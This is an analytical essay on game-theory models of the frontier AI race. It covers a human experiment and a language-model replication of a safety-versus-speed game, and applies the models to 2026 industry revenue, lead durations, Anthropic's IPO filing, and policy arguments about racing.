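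Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, because the first two groups had not behaved as they predicted. This group acted unsafely 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than the 60% group (p = 0.027) and the 90% group (p = 0.016). But the groups played on different dates and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are not significant. So the evidence that risk affected behaviour is fairly weak.

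### What predicted an unsafe move

The researchers then looked for other explanations through unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions that 338 participants in 172 pairs made from the second round on. The results below are from their fullest regression.

| Predictor of an unsafe choice | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round, participant was safe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
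| Each step ahead, if both were safe in the last round | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the participant was unsafe in the last round | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| Participant was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. A participant who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival, 43% of the time when one step ahead, and 55% of the time after an unsafe first move.

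Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind drives unsafe development. I think the evidence for this is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. The negative effect of being ahead applies when both players were safe in the last round. If both were unsafe, the coefficients add up to a positive effect of about 0.2 per step. In the simpler regression that estimates one effect for all situations, the coefficient is 0.065 and not significant. The effect in the table is also no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the first move.

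Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who tend to be unsafe anyway. This could hide a real tendency to play more safely when ahead. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving a head start to randomly chosen players.

The rules could also explain why followers take risks. Losers never have setbacks, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher income from unsafe development without any risk. Followers might therefore be making a sensible calculation rather than acting out of fear of falling behind.

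The rival's last move is a more consistent predictor, with a positive coefficient in every version of the main regression. It is less clear that people were responding to that move, because the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. The strongest predictor in the preregistered regression is the participant's own last move, with a coefficient of −0.620 (p < 0.001), which means that people who had just been unsafe tended to switch back to safety. The participant's own last move has no significant effect in the main regression.

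### Four strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han use the evolutionary model mentioned earlier, which adds a conditionally unsafe strategy (starting unsafe, then copying the rival) to the original three. A different strategy prevails at each of the three risk levels:

| Maximum risk | Strategy that prevails | Predicted unsafe choices | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
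| 10% | Always-unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Conditionally unsafe | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Conditionally safe | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The predictions in the third column come from a reconstruction of the model in *Humans Are More Diverse*, with strong selection.

At 60%, the advantage of starting unsafe is small. When a conditionally unsafe player meets a conditionally safe one, each copies the other, so they take turns being unsafe. The player who started unsafe is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. That player's expected total is about 62 points, compared with 59 for each player when both are conditionally safe.

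At 90%, winning by being unsafe is worth almost nothing. When two always-unsafe players meet, each expects only 6.8 points. A conditionally safe player who meets an always-unsafe one stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but avoids the setback and so expects 16.6 points.

Always-safe development is not an equilibrium at any of these risk levels because, as in the short race, a player facing an always-safe rival does better by being conditionally unsafe. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that player expects about 97 points, compared with 59 from always being safe.

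Participants' choices were far less extreme than the model predicts under strong selection. To fit their behaviour, the researchers lowered the intensity of selection to 0.01 and let 5% of changes be random switches to another strategy. At that intensity, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. The fitted model reproduces the higher rate of unsafe choices at 10%, but with this much noise it provides little evidence about which strategies people used.

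### What a longer race would change

The experiment can't show how race length affects behaviour, because every group's race had the same chance of ending. Some races lasted much longer than others, but only by luck, and players could not know this in advance. From the fifth round on, they could always expect four more rounds on average.

The payoffs do allow a prediction for always-safe and always-unsafe players. If a race lasts W rounds on average and the maximum risk is p, their expected totals are:

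| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 + W | 0.6W |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)(100 + 2.4W) | (1 − p)(50 + 2W) |

Fernández Domingos and Han work out the equilibria for nine rounds. The same formulas give the thresholds for longer races:

| Threshold for the maximum risk | 9 rounds | 90 rounds | Very long race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players earn more if both are safe | Above 0.132 | Above 0.391 | Above 0.500 |
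| Both safe is an equilibrium | Above 0.515 | Above 0.557 | Above 0.583 |
| Always-safe is risk-dominant | Above 0.660 | Above 0.645 | Above 0.636 |
| Both unsafe is an equilibrium | Below 0.921 | Below 0.765 | Below 0.700 |

A longer race therefore doesn't always favour safety. At a maximum risk of 54%, neither of two safe players would gain by becoming unsafe in a nine-round race, but each would in a ninety-round race. Being unsafe against a safe rival doubles a player's prize money and multiplies its income by 2.4, and income makes up more of the total in a longer race.

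At 90%, the longer race does favor safety. In a nine-round race between two unsafe players, neither would have reason to switch to safety, because the one who switched would give up any share of the prize and expect only 5.4 points. Over ninety rounds, that player would expect 54 points from income alone, more than the 23 expected from staying unsafe.

The risk-dominance threshold hardly changes with the length of the race in the experiment, whereas in Han and colleagues' model it falls from 77% in the 100-step race to 56% in the million-step race. An unsafe developer in their short race gets the prize sooner, which raises its average payoff per round. In the experiment, a race ends at the same time for both players and only total earnings count, so speed helps a player win but does not get them the prize sooner.

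Conditional safety would change the prediction much more. With that strategy available, always-unsafe development stops being an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches about 76% in the nine-round race and 22% in the ninety-round one. In the longer race, a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival earns almost 179 points with no risk of a setback. But this would not make the race much safer, because that player would develop unsafely in every round except the first.

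Like the model of Han and colleagues, these predictions assume that the maximum risk for the whole race is the same however many rounds it has. If that maximum is 60%, one unsafe round adds 6.7 percentage points of risk in a nine-round race and 0.7 points in a ninety-round race.

Researchers could test part of this without a ninety-round experiment. A nine-round race for a prize of 10 has exactly the same thresholds for the two unconditional strategies as a ninety-round race for a prize of 100, because the prize per round is the same. A separate group could play the ninety-round race. Any difference between the groups would come from having more rounds to respond to a rival, not from the size of the prize relative to income.

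### Seven language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by Fernández Domingos, Han and others, reproduces the game with language models. In the two-player version, copies of the same model played each other. The main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

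In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. For five of the models, the study also gives rates over whole races at each maximum risk:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
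| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

In this table, only the Gemini models become steadily safer as the risk rises. Claude Opus 5 reacts more sharply, choosing unsafe development in almost every decision at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%.

Groups with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers sorted the five-round sequences into eleven common patterns, leaving out those that fitted none. People showed all eleven. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its sequences fitted no pattern. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of sequences fell into three patterns. Some of this contrast is expected, since 340 different people should vary more than 60 runs of one system.

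The language models also differed in what best predicted their next move. The rival's last move had 51% of the weight in a statistical model of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, where the gap between the players had the most weight. For two of the Gemini models, the maximum risk had the most weight. For people, the rival's last move had 48% of the weight, but it helped little in predicting their choices, because the statistical model did only slightly better than guessing (a balanced accuracy of 54%, where guessing gives 50%).

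### The effect of a sentence in the prompt

The researchers also told some models what kind of executive they were playing, on a six-level scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk, as measured by the gambles, had almost no correlation with unsafe play (r = −0.015). The gambles measured a trait that people already had, while the description in the prompt works more like an instruction. A model's rate of unsafe choices in this game therefore reflects the prompt as much as the model.

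Smaller changes in presentation could also affect the model's choices. In one test, the researchers replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. The story affected how often the model chose the unsafe option when P stood for safe, but not when Q did, even though the rules and payoffs were identical.

The models also may not have understood the game. The study tests this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff. Larger models may do much better, but the study gives no comparable results for them. A model that can't work out its expected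 payoff may still produce a plausible series of moves, but those moves would be little evidence of how it weighs safety against speed.

### Races with three to five models

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races with more than two players, in 180 races with 6,120 decisions. These are the rates of unsafe choices over all risk levels:

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
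| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as rivals were added, although the payoffs gave both models more reason to be unsafe. With a fixed market, three safe players earned 0.33 each per round, four broke even and five lost 0.2 each. The results don't isolate the effect of competition, because the number of players also changed the length of the prompt and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

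When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when last. This resembles the effect that Fernández Domingos and Han report for people. When the prompt described a very risk-tolerant executive, the pattern reversed, with leaders unsafe 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. The researchers suspect that this reversal occurred because frequent unsafe moves put a player in the lead, which is also the problem with the human data. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

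### From players to companies and states

Both experiments leave out much of what companies and states face. Players couldn't talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work, and no regulator could intervene. A setback hurt only the player who had it. The human participants were individuals, aged about 28 on average, who played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, while a company's safety decisions involve many people and much larger losses.

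The experiments with language models show how particular systems act under particular prompts, which could matter if someone used those systems to make safety decisions in an AI race. The results are not a substitute for evidence about how executives or governments would act. Because each model played only copies of itself, the results also don't show how it would treat a rival with a different policy.

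The human experiment is more useful for checking the models in earlier sections. People chose unsafe development more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90%, although two safe players would have expected 59 points each and two always-unsafe players only 6.8 each. Models in which everyone settles on the most successful strategy don't predict this. However, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Some people might have taken the same risks alone.

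### Experiments that vary the horizon

No published experiment appears to vary the length of a race in which players choose between safety and speed. Zizzo's patent-race experiment had several stages but no safety choice. The closest evidence on length comes from two laboratory experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018), in which costly research moved a firm's technology up one step at a time. Stronger competition, created by lowering the profits of firms at the same level, led those firms to invest more in research. Firms that were behind invested less, especially when the time horizon was short. A longer horizon may therefore keep followers in a race, but the experiments don't show whether those followers would neglect safety to catch up.

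In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in a simulated nuclear crisis. According to *Shall we play a game*, King's College London's account of the simulation, GPT-5.2 mostly avoided escalation in open-ended games, even when this led to defeat, but escalated when it faced a deadline. This fits the argument that restraint is harder to sustain when players know when the game will end, though a losing player may also escalate because it has no time left to recover by other means. Escalating in a crisis is different from skipping safety work, so a test of the AI race itself would have to compare known and random endings in a game like that of Fernández Domingos and Han.

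## The frontier AI race of 2026 read through the models

No AI company publishes a race length or a setback probability, so anyone who applies the models to the 2026 race has to infer the parameters from revenue, release dates and public statements. No available fact about the race is a good match for the setback probability.

### Income along the way

The step benefit, b, corresponds most closely to what developers earn from the models they already sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. It had grown by $10 billion in a month. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown in the previous two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*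 (2026). The two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $130 billion, and Google and other developers add to that.

The Anthropic figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's filing for its initial public offering. OpenAI is still private, and reports about its revenue have disagreed. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. But *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an unnamed source who put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. That is $40 billion annualized, which fits a rate of $50 billion at the end of the quarter much better than $70 billion.

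Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the same quarter, but the two figures are not fully comparable. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Revenue also overstates what the companies gain from each step, so it is best treated as an upper limit on b. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These losses include both the cost of serving customers, which reduces b, and the cost of building the next model, which is the cost of taking the next step and doesn't reduce b. If b meant income after all costs, neither company would earn anything along the way, and the race would look more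 like a patent race, in which staying costs money and a follower may quit.

### How far away the prize is

People who think there is something to win tend to predict that the decisive systems will arrive soon. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, include a forecast by Brundage that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give no date because they deny that the competition has an endpoint.

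The race length, W, is the number of steps rather than years, but the length of a step doesn't affect how B/W compares with b. We can therefore compare the prize per year of racing with the income per year.

The prize itself is the hardest quantity to pin down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but nobody knows how much of that the first developer could keep. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the winner's prize is $10 trillion. With the speed advantage, the detection probability of 10% and the ratio of safety cost to income from the earlier examples, Han and colleagues' equations give these thresholds for two developers:

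| Years to the prize | Market income per year | Prize divided by total income | Collective threshold | Risk-dominance threshold for always-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $130 billion | 38 | 34% | 78% |
| 20 | $130 billion | 3.8 | 36% | 75% |
| 20 | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 43% | 67% |
| No prize | Any | 0 | 49% | 56% |

Moving the prize from two years away to twenty barely changes the thresholds if income stays at its present level. Income growth changes them more, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). So people who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive could still agree that this is a short race in Han and colleagues' sense, if they also agree that the prize is enormous.

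Stock market valuations don't show how large investors think the prize is. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, or 17 times its annualised revenue. An investor could justify that price by expecting ordinary sales to keep growing for many years, which would suggest a long race, or by expecting a 10% chance of winning a $14 trillion prize, which would suggest a short one.

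### When customers want the newest model

Large income during the race seems to fit a long race, which has a lower risk-dominance threshold, but this conclusion depends on who gets the income. Han and colleagues' model assumes that a safe developer still keeps 40% of the market against an unsafe rival that is 1.5 times as fast.

Falling behind may hurt a developer more in the real market than in the race models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from AI models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This implies that the speed advantage, s, is greater than 1, but it doesn't show how much greater.

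If the faster developer took the whole market in every round, the risk-dominance threshold for always-safe development in a very long race would rise from 56% to 93%. The collective threshold would stay at 49%, so the dilemma zone would be about as wide as in the 100-step race. Competition for each round's market would be enough to make developers cut corners, even without a final prize.

Retaliation might not help either. If customers bought whichever model was further ahead, a conditionally safe developer would stay half a step behind and never recover its lost income, as happens in the short race.

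The 80% figure does not show that the market works this way. Anthropic's existing customers may have moved to its newer models, and a company with a slightly weaker model can keep customers by charging less. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic's by about 47%, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic grew this much during what *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a rough patch in relative model quality. Anthropic's growth had been above 140% the quarter before, so it probably lost some business by falling behind, but far from the whole market.

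### How long leads last

No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led for long, according to Yeni Şafak. The newspaper also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. In an earlier case described by Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors had learned from the release itself that the approach was worth pursuing.

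This is leapfrogging and rapid imitation rather than a decisive lead. It also suggests that luck plays a large part in who is ahead, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model reduces the temptation to give up safety for a little more speed. But the record can only show that leads have not been decisive so far.

Anthropic attributes the short lag to policy failures that the US government could correct. It argues that Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in foreign data centres and training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Anthropic thinks American companies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped all this. Arbel and Tokson also cite distillation, but as one of many leaks that nobody can fully stop, along with published papers and researchers moving between companies. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades,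 such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, tighter controls should stretch the lag of Chinese models from months to years, but if Arbel and Tokson's is right, the lag should stay short.

Self-improving AI could break the pattern. Anthropic argues that the benefits of computing power already compound, because companies with more of it can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this feedback will speed up as models do more of the research. In terms of Sytsma's model of economic advantage, Anthropic is claiming that better AI directly speeds up its own improvement. Arbel and Tokson answer that technological progress usually meets diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity will limit it, and that followers will catch up once their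 own systems begin to improve themselves.

Their last point depends on what the leader can do before the follower reaches the same stage. Suppose self-improvement made the leader progress ten times as fast, and the follower got there four months later. In those four months, the leader would have made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at its old speed. A lag that means little today could then be decisive, but only if the leader could use the time to shut its rival out.

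### Promises to slow down

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Anews.

The company's S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, is more guarded. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. The two statements may be compatible, because one concerns how long Anthropic will test a particular system and the other how fast the frontier should move. Still, a company that needs months of extra testing while its rivals release their models is slowing down alone.

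A promise that depends on others resembles conditional safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, such conditions can sustain restraint when rivals see each other's progress quickly. Outside evaluators could therefore matter more than the promise, if they report what they see. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making a conditional promise if competitors never join, so the promise is weak evidence of whether Anthropic thinks it is in a short race or a long one.

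Anthropic's financial commitments make waiting expensive, because a pause would delay the income meant to cover them without delaying the payments. The company has disclosed about $895 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Some of these contracts may be cancellable, but in October Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic would owe at least $417 billion whatever happened to its business.

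The filing also shows why a company might feel that little time remains. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In an amended version, Anthropic told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, although no current model has been found to exceed it. Anthropic does not expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

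Such beliefs affect the race even if they are wrong. Nobody has yet won the final prize, so companies have no winner to imitate and must act on what they expect the prize to be. If a developer sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of products a year but believes that self-improving AI will soon make those sales trivial, it has the incentives of a short race.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

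Abraham and colleagues built their model at RAND so that people with opposing views could state their disagreement in the same terms. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI receives V₁, and the other receives V₂. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm H when AGI arrives.

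A country gains by accelerating alone when

(½ − x)(V₁ − V₂) > H.

Suppose V₁ is 100, V₂ is 20 and x is 25%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 20, before subtracting the harm H. If H is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and expect 50 each, although they would expect 60 each at the baseline pace. If H is 30, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so both staying at the baseline becomes an equilibrium. Both accelerating remains an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the harm whether or not it accelerates too.

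A second version adds time. In each round AGI arrives with probability q, so the race lasts 1/q rounds on average. In rounds when it does not arrive, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI. Let m be a country's return when both keep to the baseline, and n its return when it accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, both staying at the baseline is an equilibrium when

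[q/(1 − q)] × [(½ − x)(V₁ − V₂) − H] < m − n.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the interim returns then matter more. That is true only if the slower pace earns more money before AGI arrives. With H at 10, cooperation holds in a race that lasts two rounds on average only if accelerating alone costs a country more than 10 per round. In a race that lasts twenty, a cost of about 0.5 per round is enough. With H at 30, a longer race makes cooperation harder. Cooperation holds in the two-round race unless accelerating alone earns at least 10 more per round, while in the twenty-round race an extra 0.6 is enough to end it.

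A greater distance to AGI therefore strengthens the effect of interim income, whether that income favors speed or safety. In Han and colleagues' long race, for example, going faster earns more against a safe rival unless the probability of a setback exceeds about 54%.

Countries may also be able to react to each other. Suppose both use a grim trigger, with acceleration as the punishment, and interim returns are the same at either pace. The RAND formulas then allow lasting restraint when

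q < H/[(½ − x)(V₁ − V₂)].

With H at 10, this means a race of more than two rounds on average, even though the one-off game with the same numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats improves its odds for only one round but exposes itself to the harm whenever AGI arrives. As in other repeated games, restraint lasts only if countries notice cheating quickly and cheating leaves no lasting lead. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because of the first condition. If progress compounds, as Anthropic expects, a round of acceleration would create a lasting lead.

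### What each position would have to show

The US government has presented the competition as one to be won. Arbel and Tokson quote its AI Action Plan, which sets the goal of global dominance and compares the contest to the space race. They also quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In RAND's terms, he thinks the gain from accelerating is larger than H. To defend this view, the government would have to show that the prize, B, is large and that the winner could keep it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military victory would require a country to use its lead to disable its rival permanently, and that officials should say so if that is the plan.

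Anthropic makes a different case for urgency. It warns in its paper that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest with a brief opportunity to gain a lead that matters. Its B is therefore the lasting value of having been ahead around 2028, when democracies, rather than an authoritarian government, could set the rules for AI. Even in the paper's favourable scenario, China reaches the same capabilities in 2029 or 2030, so Anthropic would have to show why that value survives afterwards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

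The paper argues that a large national lead would also help safety, since companies in a neck-and-neck race feel pressure to release models without enough testing. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this for two evenly matched teams. But the 12 to 24 month lead over China that Anthropic has in mind would not widen the much smaller gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The risk-dominance threshold for three developers in a short race is 88%, whether or not they are in the same country.

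Arbel and Tokson's position implies that W has no meaning and that b matters instead. It requires the prize for being first to stay small, so self-improvement must not give the leader a lasting advantage. If followers copy quickly, V₂ is close to V₁. Raising V₂ from 20 to 90 in the example would reduce the gain from accelerating alone from 20 to 2.5, so even a modest harm would remove the prisoner's dilemma. The countries could still both accelerate because each expected the other to. Arbel and Tokson's warning that talk of a race may create one therefore applies when there are two equilibria, because expectations then decide the outcome, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

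Even if the race has no finish line, a careful company could still lose business to faster competitors. Arbel and Tokson expect that, without a government policy of racing, ordinary competition and the fear of liability would lead developers to balance speed and safety better. This requires that income not go mostly to whoever has the newest model, and their evidence on that is mixed. They report that users switch easily between models, which would hurt a slow developer, but also that users care about cost and reliability, which would help one.

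Kreps and Brundage disagree about the effect of the race's length in years, which W doesn't capture. Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage answers that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Suppose the uncertainty carries a 2% risk of catastrophic conflict each year. Shortening the race from ten years to four would lower the total risk from about 18% to 8%, and would be worthwhile if the extra haste added less than about an 11% chance of some other disaster. Kreps would have to show that shortening the race reduces the risk of conflict by enough to outweigh the danger of hurrying. Han and colleagues' model doesn't include this risk from waiting.
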